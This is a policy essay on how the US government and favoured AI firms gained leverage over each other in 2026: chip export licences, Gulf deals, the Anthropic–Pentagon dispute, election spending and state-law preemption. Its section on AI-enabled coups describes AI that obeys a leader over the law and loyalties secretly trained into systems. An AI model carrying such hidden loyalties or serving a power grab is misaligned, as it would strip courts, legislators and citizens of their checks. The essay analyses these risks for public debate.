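Even AI firms that don't need the government's money need its permission. A chip company cannot ship its best products to many countries without a licence, and a lab cannot use a data centre that has no electricity. Officials have wide discretion over these decisions. The Commerce Department judges export packages by the national interest, without a fixed scoring formula, so two similar applicants could get different answers and neither could prove unfairness. Companies therefore have reason to stay on good terms with the administration even if they receive no money from it. The government can gain a great deal of influence over them at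 very little cost to the budget.

The government in turn depends on the labs, and the number of suppliers affects how well it can enforce its rules. An agency that can move its work from one lab to another within a month can enforce its rules on both, but one that has built its systems around a single model would disrupt its own work by punishing the supplier. The government has so far kept its options open by signing up four labs and 24 Genesis partners. An exclusive data agreement or a large stake in one lab would narrow those options, possibly long before the HHI changed.

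Clear rules could preserve much of the support while reducing the government's influence over the firms that receive it. Congress could require Commerce to publish its reasons for each designation, set licence deadlines that apply to every exporter, and bar agencies from making permits conditional on giving the government shares or showing political loyalty. These rules would somewhat reduce officials' flexibility in negotiating with foreign governments. But companies would have less need to please whoever was in office if they knew that meeting published conditions would get them a licence.

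## Cases where firms, the government and the aim of the race pulled apart

Several disputes in 2026 suggest that the interests of a favoured firm, its government and the democratic cause can differ widely, although the case for national champions assumes they roughly align. Journalists and congressional committees investigate conflict far more than quiet cooperation, so these disputes don't show how often such differences arise.

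### Selling chips to China

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the United States received 25% of the sales. The H200 can train and run advanced models, but Nvidia is still barred from selling its faster chips there. A month later the Bureau of Industry and Security, which had refused such sales by default, began to review applications case by case. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), applicants had to show that the exports would not reduce supply for American customers, that the buyers screened their own customers, and that the chips had passed independent tests in the United States.

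Companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The bureau approved 879,868 of them, or about 26%, between December 2025 and May 2026. The table lists the main buyers named in press accounts of the records.

| Buyer, including subsidiaries | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved |
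|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – |
| DiDi | – | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – |
| BYD | 4,000 | – |

Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though some approved buyers were added to the list only after getting their licences. The four account for 272,000, or 31%, of the 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips approved for China. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, also said that Nvidia had named two suspected smuggling fronts in its applications. Nvidia replied that its shipments were legal and that the review had taken more than half a year. One analyst thought that approving one chip in four did not look careless (Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026)).

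The records, dated 11 May, mark the chips as "approved, not shipped", so they don't show how many reached China. Nvidia later reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales there in the quarter that ended on 25 October, or about 80,000 chips if an H200 costs about $30,000. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld permission for large-scale imports, and that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

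The same analyst called the shipments "a rounding error" compared with the world market for AI chips. For a single lab they could still matter a great deal. If each chip is about as fast as those in the Colossus supercomputer and runs at 40% of its peak speed, 75,000 of them would complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in

10²⁶ / (0.4 × 75,000 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3.3 million seconds,

or 39 days. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train, according to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. With 10,000 chips, the same run would take more than nine months. The licences could therefore have brought several Chinese companies up to the scale of a frontier training run, but the deliveries Reuters describes would leave most of them well short of it.

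### The government's share and the case for selling

The government collects its 25% as an import duty. Nvidia's supplier makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the chips pass through the United States on their way to China so that the duty can be charged. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains the arrangement. The duty on a $30,000 chip would be $7,500. If Nvidia and AMD sold every approved chip at that price, the government would collect about $6.6 billion, twice what it budgeted for non-defence AI research in 2025.

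The government doesn't charge this duty on chips for American data centres, so it earns more when a chip goes to Alibaba than when it goes to OpenAI. There is no evidence that the money decided any application, and officials did not approve most of the chips that companies asked to sell. But the duty gives officials a reason to approve sales that they are supposed to judge by their effect on national security.

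Defenders of Nvidia's chip sales to China usually argue that the sales keep China dependent on American technology. Engineers who use Nvidia's chips write software for those chips, so switching to Chinese ones later is expensive. On this view, the sales also take orders from Chinese chipmakers and help fund Nvidia's research, and Washington can still cut off the supply. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on a podcast in April that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

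Mast objects that China would probably overtake the United States if it could buy Nvidia's chips freely (Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026)). Chinese labs have good researchers but too little compute, and the sales would relieve that shortage. By Tadepalli's rule, doubling a lab's research compute speeds up its software progress by about 37%, a factor of 2^0.45. After a classified briefing in April, Mast and the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee (2026) said the chip controls had strengthened America's advantage and called for closing the loopholes in them.

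Beijing's behaviour has weakened the argument that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American technology. It restricted H200 imports to reduce that reliance, and by January David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, was saying that China was "rejecting" the chip (Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). If Beijing lets in enough chips to help its labs but too few for them to rely on, the United States gives up some of its lead and gets little leverage in return. Supporters can answer that Beijing would not keep the chips out unless dependence were a real danger to it. That is a fair point about the leverage the chips could provide, but Washington can't use that leverage while China declines to buy them.

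Sitaraman warned that technology companies can also come to depend on China. Nvidia got about 9.5% of its revenue from customers in China and Hong Kong, which gives it a strong reason to oppose export controls whatever their merits. The government was divided too, even on the Republican side. Mast sponsored a bill to limit the president's discretion over chip exports, and Sacks opposed it.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China but did not explain why. Nvidia also set up a board committee on national security and export controls. Huang had resigned days earlier, but by the end of the month he was back as chief executive and due to testify to Congress (Dille (2026), in *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*).

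### Renting chips in other countries

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could rent time on one in a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of that gap. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social networks use, on the grounds that they pose less danger.

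That exemption could be hard to police because the same chips can switch between ranking videos and training a language model, and the data centre's owner may not know which its customer is doing. ByteDance, for example, has large businesses in both.

The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews both H200 sales and compute rentals case by case, so approving sales while restricting rentals may mean that officials want to choose which Chinese companies get American compute, rather than stop all of them. But the bureau, which had approved the H200 licences, took the unusual step of announcing that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rental rule and directed it to act. This may be a sign of disagreement inside the administration.

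The rule also favours large American companies. Because of the risk of smuggling, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States and the parties file the required reports. Amazon can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. The exemption has a sensible basis, since American courts and regulators can reach Amazon's managers, but it gives the hyperscalers an advantage over local competitors without a subsidy or a merger.

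### Chips for the Gulf monarchies

Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are monarchies whose citizens cannot vote their rulers out. In November 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to let up to 300,000 advanced chips go to Qatar by the end of 2028. Qatar's national AI company, QAI, can have 100,000 of them, and the other 200,000 are for data centres that American companies run there. The department had separately authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*).

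Humain belongs to the Saudi state's Public Investment Fund. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that in October Humain expanded a deal with Nvidia by 84 megawatts of computing capacity, 50 of them for an unnamed American customer. In that part of the deal, the Saudi government acts more as a supplier of computing capacity for American AI than as a buyer of it.

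The strategic case for these deals is reasonable. The Gulf states have the money and energy that American AI companies need. If the United States refused them chips, the Gulf states could buy Chinese ones and invest in Chinese labs. Two thirds of the chips for Qatar will be in data centres run by American companies, and the agreement sets rules on who can enter the buildings, who can log in, and how operators check their customers' identities.

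Those rules are designed to stop the chips from reaching the wrong foreign users. The conditions the department announced do not cover how Qatar's government may use AI on the people it rules. QAI would have 100,000 chips, half as many as Colossus had in early 2025, though they would probably be faster. Amodei considers undemocratic countries with large data centres a greater danger than AI companies.

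The phrase "for democracies" could mean that only democracies get the most powerful AI. The Gulf deals are incompatible with that. It could also mean that democracies set the terms on which others get it, as in Amodei's entente strategy. The deals could fit this meaning if their terms served a democratic purpose, for instance if the United States would stop supplying chips to a government that used them to track dissidents. Without such a condition, the aim is closer to keeping America ahead of China.

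Keeping America ahead of China is a legitimate aim, and many people would support a champions policy for that reason alone. But they could not then justify the policy as protecting people from autocracy in general. Similarly, officials describe the export programme's customers as "trusted partners", and its rules exclude members from countries of concern but do not require buyers to be democracies.

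### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The most open dispute between the government and a favoured firm was over the military use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic had supplied Claude for classified work but ruled out its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision. The Defense Department refused to accept any restrictions. It then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security, which limits the use of its products in government work.

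The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes the dispute as being about who may set the boundary between safe use and strategically necessary use. The government holds that the law, not a supplier, should determine what the armed forces may do. Voters can remove a president but have no say over Anthropic's board. A commander also needs to know that a system will work in an emergency, but a supplier that disapproves of an operation might be able to change how its model behaves.

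Anthropic's position follows from Amodei's fear that AI could let a government repress its citizens without needing many people to cooperate. Laws written before such systems existed may permit surveillance that used to be impractical because it took too many analysts. A company is also normally free to decide what it sells. A government that dislikes the terms can buy from someone else, and the Pentagon could do so because it had also signed contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI.

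The last point is Anthropic's best, because it separates the refusal to buy from the designation. Elected officials should be able to reject a contract whose conditions they dislike, but they need a further argument to show that a company asking for those conditions is a danger to the country. The government's best reply is that a model built into a contractor's software could cause the same trouble as one the military bought directly, so ending its own contract would not be enough.

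The courts have reached different conclusions. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* in The Next Web (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

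The majority's reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic, because OpenAI, Google and xAI can also change the models they run for customers. If that ability is itself a risk, each of them could face the same finding, and the safest supplier is one that hands over its model and sets no conditions. If the risk is instead a company's willingness to object, the designation depends on the company's opinions, which is uncomfortably close to what the California court condemned.

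The designation also fits badly with the rest of the government's policy. In the same month that the appeals ruling stood, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the administration planned to name Anthropic a national champion. In June, after the dispute had begun, reports suggested that the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

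### The limits on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In June 2026 the government also restricted access to Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's more restricted Mythos 5. It believed someone had found a way around the model's safeguards but did not publish its evidence. Anthropic replied that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. The Commerce Department reviewed the security concerns and lifted its export limits on both models on 30 June (Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

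The government may have been right to act first and investigate afterwards, because a model that can find software weaknesses could do serious harm within days. Outsiders can't judge that without the evidence. The Cairo Review argues that the more important question was who had the authority to decide. Cloud providers, intelligence agencies, Anthropic and the White House appear to have improvised a procedure.

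Amazon's cloud unit reportedly gave the warning that started the affair. It supplies much of Anthropic's compute and earns money from Claude, so it had reasons to keep the model available, but Amazon also develops its own models. If a lab's cloud provider can trigger a government restriction on the lab's main product, the few companies that own the data centres have power over the labs beyond the price of chips. Even if Amazon acted in good faith, that is a reason to want clear procedures and several possible cloud providers.

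A June executive order left the system voluntary. Labs may give the government access to a new model for classified tests 30 days before release, and they need no licence to release it. But several AI executives reportedly believe that officials expect early access anyway. Refusing would be risky for a lab after the Fable affair, because the government had just shown it could restrict a product already on the market.

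Foreign customers will have noticed too. A hospital in Brazil that builds its records system on Claude has to consider that Washington might suddenly cut it off. The hospital can instead download a Chinese open-weight model and keep running it whatever either government decides. The Cairo Review expects such disputes to make these models more attractive. American companies would then lose some of the foreign market share that the export programme is meant to win.

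### The request about cryptography

The most recent disagreement concerns cryptography, which protects bank transfers, messages and state secrets. In early December, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The labs had told the government about weaknesses their models had found. In a joint statement on 5 December, they announced no pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against the use of their models to develop new attacks.

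The agency has good reasons to want secrecy while people repair the systems at risk. But its two jobs, protecting American communications and breaking into foreign ones, can conflict, because a weakness that everyone repairs is no longer useful for spying. The labs want to publish impressive results but avoid blame for a disaster. Banks and ordinary users mostly want to be told what to replace and by when.

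Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay in one country or a few labs. The measured gap between American and Chinese models supports her argument. If Chinese labs are three or four months behind, they may find the same weaknesses by the spring, while many organisations need years to replace their encryption. A pause would then be useful mainly for deciding how to warn people, and it would be harmful if it delayed the search for better encryption.

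Having few frontier labs did help here in one respect. The NSA could reach the leading researchers by approaching two companies, which could agree on a common statement within days. With thirty labs at the frontier, one might have published the details before anyone could stop it. This argument for having few labs weakens as others catch up.

### Who has leverage over whom

A government that creates a single champion may come to rely on it too much to punish it. Each side's bargaining power depends on what it would lose by walking away. Suppose an agency gets $10 billion a year of value from the best model and would get $9 billion from the second best. The leading lab can demand up to $1 billion a year in higher prices or unwelcome conditions, plus the cost of switching, before the agency does better by leaving. If the two labs merge and no other lab comes close, the agency's only alternative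 is to do without, and the merged lab can demand up to $10 billion a year.

The government's leverage over a lab comes mainly from its power to restrict the lab's business, since the Pentagon's contract with Anthropic was tiny compared with what Anthropic spends on compute. An export restriction can cut off every foreign customer at once, and a supply-chain designation can scare away companies that work for the government. Nvidia is also exposed, because a change in licensing policy can open or close a market worth billions of dollars.

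Competition between labs makes the government less dependent on any one of them, but it doesn't protect the labs from the government. The Pentagon could act against Anthropic partly because it had three other labs to turn to. Being able to switch is desirable when a lab breaks the law or overcharges, but dangerous when officials want to punish it for criticising them or for refusing to help them abuse their power. Merging the labs would make a threat to cut off the merged lab less credible, but only by making the government more dependent on its owners. Independent courts and published licensing rules can protect a firm without increasing the government's dependence on it.

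If the government grows more dependent on the labs, it may try to escape that dependence by taking more control of them. The Cairo Review predicts that this will happen in stages, starting with compulsory reporting and tests, then required permission for particular training runs and releases, and finally secure facilities and priority access for the military. It describes outright nationalisation as unlikely without a crisis, because taking over a lab would raise hard constitutional and commercial questions. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn already mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence.

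China's government has far more power over its companies than the US government does, but the Cairo Review predicts that it will steer its labs rather than seize them, because a takeover could drive away the researchers who make them valuable. The US government faces the same limit, because even though it can compel a company to hand over a model, it would find it much harder to make the staff build the next one.

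A firm and a government with power over each other may also make a deal that benefits them both. In the H200 arrangement, Nvidia got customers and the Treasury got a quarter of the proceeds. If the critics are right about the chips, the deal also weakened the American lead in AI, a loss that neither party bore directly.

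## Whether power is concentrating within democracies

The H200 arrangement was at least public, and voters can punish the officials who agreed to it. Whether concentrated power at home is less dangerous than losing the AI race to China depends largely on whether disclosure and elections keep working as checks while AI companies and the government gain power. These checks could fail in several ways.

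A company could gain so much influence over officials that it in effect writes its own rules, though size alone is not enough for that. Marciniak argues that a company's decisions come to resemble government when people need its service, cannot easily replace it, cannot see how it decides and have no effective way to appeal. A university whose research depends on one cloud company's chips may be in that position, but a clinic that can switch to another lab's model within a week is not, however large the lab.

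A government could also use companies to do what the law makes difficult for it to do directly. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. Federal agencies have since bought location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. AI makes such data far more useful. A company that needs export licences and electricity permits would also find it hard to refuse officials who ask for its help.

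The least likely and worst possibility is that a few people inside a company or the government take control of the state. Protecting against one danger can make another worse. A stronger government can more easily restrain companies, but also misuse them. Limits on campaign donations would reduce companies' influence but would not stop a president whose AI obeyed every order.

### How AI could make a coup easier

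Seizing power normally requires many people to occupy ministries, guard prisoners and run the tax office, and any of them can refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove the need for these people's cooperation by doing the work itself.

A leader who tries to seize power has to rely on soldiers and police who may hold back in ways that machines built to obey him would not. This mattered in South Korea in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Within three hours, 190 lawmakers had got inside and voted unanimously to end martial law. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon four months later, gave some of the credit to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police officers who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

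Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry that leaders could openly staff agencies or armies with AI that obeys them rather than the law, and that someone could secretly train a loyalty into a system that others then buy and rely on. Their third concern, that a small group could have sole use of AI far better than anyone else's, bears most directly on national champions. Judges, legislators and loyal officers would then have to resist that group with weaker tools, and may not notice the plot in time. If many institutions have equally good AI, they can use it to detect the attempt and defend themselves. So the number of companies matters less than the gap between the best system that a few people can use privately and the best one available to everyone else.

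That gap is currently modest, judging by Anthropic's index and the short lag of open-weight models. But if AI progress sped up sharply, a lag of a few months could mean a much larger difference in ability.

The argument also depends on AI being able to replace most of the people a coup requires. Software will probably replace intelligence analysts sooner than soldiers, so for some time a plotter would still need troops or a great many robots. The plotter would also need the public to cooperate afterwards. Workers who refuse to do their jobs can make a country ungovernable, though they would lose that power if AI did most of the jobs.

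### Whether fewer labs means more danger

It does not follow directly from the danger of exclusive access that a country with fewer labs is at greater risk. Each lab is a place where a plot could start, as well as an organisation that might discover a plot elsewhere. Suppose that over some period there is a 2% chance of a serious attempt at each of *n* labs, and that each of the other labs has a chance *d* of exposing it in time. The expected number of successful attempts, which at these low levels is close to the probability of one, is

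0.02 × n × (1 − d)ⁿ⁻¹.

The percentages are invented, but the pattern is informative.

| Number of labs | Risk if d = 20% | Risk if d = 50% | Risk if d = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

Adding a lab to *n* existing ones reduces the risk only if *d*, the chance that a given lab exposes another, is greater than 1/(*n* + 1). A second lab therefore helps only if that chance is above 50%, and a fifth only if it is above 20%.

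Labs study one another's products and hire one another's staff, but they see little of what their rivals do with unreleased models. Their chance of exposing a secret plot may therefore be low, which favours having fewer labs. But the formula holds the chance of an attempt at each lab constant. A merged lab might have a longer lead and closer ties to the president, and both would make an attempt more tempting. At *d* = 20%, replacing five labs with one is safer only if the chance of an attempt at the merged lab stays below about 4%.

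Separate labs are not fully independent either. Marciniak points out that competing models may all depend on the same cloud company, chip supplier or distribution platform. A cloud company involved in a plot could cut off a lab that was about to expose it. A president can send the same order to five labs as easily as to one, but having five makes it more likely that at least one will refuse and go to court, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon.

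Employees can act as a check even if there is only one lab. In 2018 thousands of Google workers protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and the company let it lapse. But employees can also overrule the board that is supposed to supervise a lab's chief executive. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within days. Many of them held shares that his dismissal put at risk. They had this leverage because the company was worth little without them. A lab whose AI did most of the research would lose much less from a walkout.

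### Money in the 2026 elections

The evidence about companies' influence over politics is much better than the evidence about coups. Federal disclosures show that OpenAI spent $1.76 million on lobbying in 2024 and Anthropic spent $720,000, and that each spent about $3 million in 2025. These sums are small by Washington standards, since Meta spent about $24 million in 2024.

Far more money went into elections, mostly through super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts on a campaign if they do not coordinate with the candidate. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress during the 2026 cycle, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The money came from two opposing networks, and Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, gives more detail on who funded them.

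| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, with one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Prominent donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Dario Amodei, $1 million; Anthropic gave millions to a related non-profit on condition that it not use them on elections |
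| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

Bores, a New York state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier models. He was running for the Democratic nomination in a Manhattan congressional district, and more than a quarter of the AI super PACs' spending went to his race. He came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

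Leading the Future could count Bores's defeat as a success, but the winner did not share its views. Public First spent nearly twice as much and lost. It is hard to tell from the result whether either side's money changed any votes, since much of it may have cancelled out. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the pro-industry groups' aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing lawmakers who push them. A lawmaker in another state might conclude from the Bores race that writing an AI law brings $8 million of hostile advertising, or that it brings $15 million of support.

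After the primaries, the networks spent more cautiously. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, and quoted a campaign finance researcher who thought the companies had underestimated public anger over data centres. Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The networks' largest expenditure in a competitive general election race was $4.8 million, which two groups linked to Leading the Future spent in support of Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Democrats took control of Congress, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits voters' opposition to data centres with helping them in important races.

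Win rates are a poor measure of such groups' influence, because a group can reach almost any win rate by giving small sums to candidates who are certain to win. The AI networks borrowed their approach from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, which advertised that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

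Political spending may influence lawmakers even when the spender loses the election. White thinks much of Fairshake's power comes from lawmakers' fear of it. In 2024 Fairshake took credit for removing Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, which other senators could take as a warning. In 2026 the industry spent $64 million to keep him from returning, but he won, so the threat should now be less frightening. Still, nobody can count the bills that lawmakers were too afraid to introduce.

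The companies could easily afford to try again. The $79 million that the two AI networks spent is about what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure every 17 hours in the third quarter of 2026. Elections restrained the companies in 2026 because voters disliked what the companies were building, not because they ran out of money. Disagreement among the companies also helped restrain them. If the companies merged, or agreed on what they wanted from Congress, no company would have a commercial reason to fund the opposing side.

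### The campaign to override state laws

Companies and the Trump administration have cited the race with China most openly when opposing state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against pausing those laws, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*. Quinlan (2025) reports in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were circulating a new version of the pause by November. They failed to get one into the annual defence bill.

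President Trump then acted without Congress, issuing the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025) on 11 December 2025. He wrote that the United States was in a race with its adversaries and that, to win, its AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". He told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. States with laws on that list could lose some federal broadband money, and agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants.

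An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Trump could ask courts to strike state laws down and Congress to replace them, and he could put financial pressure on states in the meantime. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would leave in place state rules on child safety, most state rules on data centres, and rules on states' own use of AI. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Executive Order to Combat State AI Regulation* reports that technology companies and industry groups supported the order, while civil rights and consumer groups denounced it.

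Trump's best argument for a single national rule was about start-ups rather than China. If obeying each state's law cost $100,000 a year, obeying fifty would cost $5 million. That could ruin a start-up with revenue of $10 million, while Google could easily afford it. A national rule might therefore make the industry less concentrated. The argument is weaker for laws aimed at frontier labs, such as California's 2025 law, which reserves most of its duties for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

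The argument about China is harder to assess, because the order contains no estimate of how much state laws slow American labs. Given how much the labs spend on compute, the cost of writing safety reports is probably trivial for them. A law that delayed the release of models by months would matter more, because the lead over Chinese models is only a few months. The AI Now Institute pointed out in 2023 that warnings about unregulated Chinese competitors ignored China's growing body of rules on data security and privacy.

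By 2026 lawmakers were discussing overriding state laws as part of a bargain. A draft by the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte would suspend state laws for three years under a new federal framework (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), though one safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In September Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state laws but also require developers to design their models to prevent catastrophes (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The bill would let the government stop the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in court.

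Such a bill would give Leading the Future the national rulebook it wants, but not the light regulation. Overriding state laws can therefore weaken or strengthen the restraints on AI companies, depending on what replaces those laws. But even a strict federal law would leave fewer authorities to enforce the restraints, and no state could step in if the responsible agency neglected its job.

### Rules that changed, and who changed them

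In 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper arguing that four House antitrust bills would endanger national security. Twelve former defence and intelligence officials followed with a similar letter. According to the AI Now Institute, a *Politico* investigation found that all twelve had ties to organisations linked to or funded by large technology companies. None of the bills became law. The companies sought that outcome, but opponents in both parties also had their own reasons for opposing the bills, and most bills fail.

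Colorado is a clearer case of retreat. In 2024 it passed a law against discrimination by AI systems in areas such as hiring and lending. It postponed the start date in 2025 and had repealed the law by July 2026, though federal officials were still citing it as an example of bad regulation (Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). Companies had lobbied against the law, and Trump had singled it out in his order. But the governor who signed it had expressed doubts from the start, so it might have been in trouble even without the lobbying or the order.

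In other states, lawmakers ended up with weaker rules rather than none. California's governor vetoed a strict bill on frontier models in 2024, after OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed it. The next year he signed a milder one that Anthropic supported. New York's governor signed Bores's RAISE Act in December 2025, but only after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The companies probably had real influence, since the final laws moved towards what they had asked for, but most of them would have preferred to avoid these laws altogether.

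The federal government has also refused the companies some favours. AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they could coordinate a slowdown in development, but they did not get it. The administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A slowdown might have made AI safer, and officials might also have been right to distrust the companies' motives.

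In Minnesota, an AI company and the federal government have acted together against a state law. The state banned AI tools that create realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs, with a penalty of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued in July 2026, and the Justice Department supported it (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). In September a federal judge refused to suspend the law. The court resisted both a large company and the federal government, but on narrow grounds. The judge objected mainly that xAI had waited almost three months after the law passed before suing (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). xAI has appealed.

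### Government power out of public view

Officials can pressure a company in a private meeting, without leaving the public records that campaign spending and lawsuits do. *The Big AI State* (Chen, 2026) argues that critics are wrong to accuse the Trump administration of deregulating AI, because it is intervening heavily to pursue its own political goals. In Chen's view, companies that need the administration's permission have reason to keep quiet when officials misuse the power to grant it.

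The government's review of new frontier models is the most worrying case so far. It is officially voluntary, and the public knows little about how it works. An ethics watchdog has sued for records of what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime" (Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*). Officials have good reasons to keep some test results secret, such as a model's ability to help make a weapon. They have much less reason to hide which companies they have asked to delay a release, or under what legal authority. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a government had used this informal power to keep a dangerous model off the market or to get a company to change how its model answers questions about the president.

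The Senate draft would give the government more power than it has now but would also make that power easier to challenge, because a company could sue over a formal order much more easily than over a hint.

### What the public wants

In April and May 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed AI development, and developing AI as fast as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group chaired by Eric Schmidt that campaigns for American leadership in AI and had no obvious interest in this result. But the question did not mention China, and more people might have chosen speed if they had been told that the rules could let China take the lead, rather than only that they could slow development.

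People were also wary of companies. In a separate Gallup survey with Bentley University in May 2025, 31% of 3,007 adults said they trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, up from 21% two years earlier. People who distrust businesses may still want them to beat Chinese ones, and may not want the government to own them. Neither question tested support for government ownership.

In November 2026, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Stan reports. They were voting on buildings near their homes that would affect land, water and electricity bills, and such questions tend to reach the ballot where opposition is already strong. Some of these voters may want America to have more compute than China but not want to live next to a data centre. Still, it is hard to claim that the public has accepted powerful AI companies in order to win the AI race.

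### Comparing the harms

A Chinese lead in AI could harm Americans to very different degrees. In the mildest cases, American companies would lose sales and Chinese spies would read more of the US government's messages. More seriously, Chinese hackers could shut down hospitals or power stations, or China could force the United States to abandon Taiwan. In most of these cases, Americans could still vote, criticise the government and organise a response. They would lose those freedoms only if China could dictate how the United States was governed, which would require an enormous lead.

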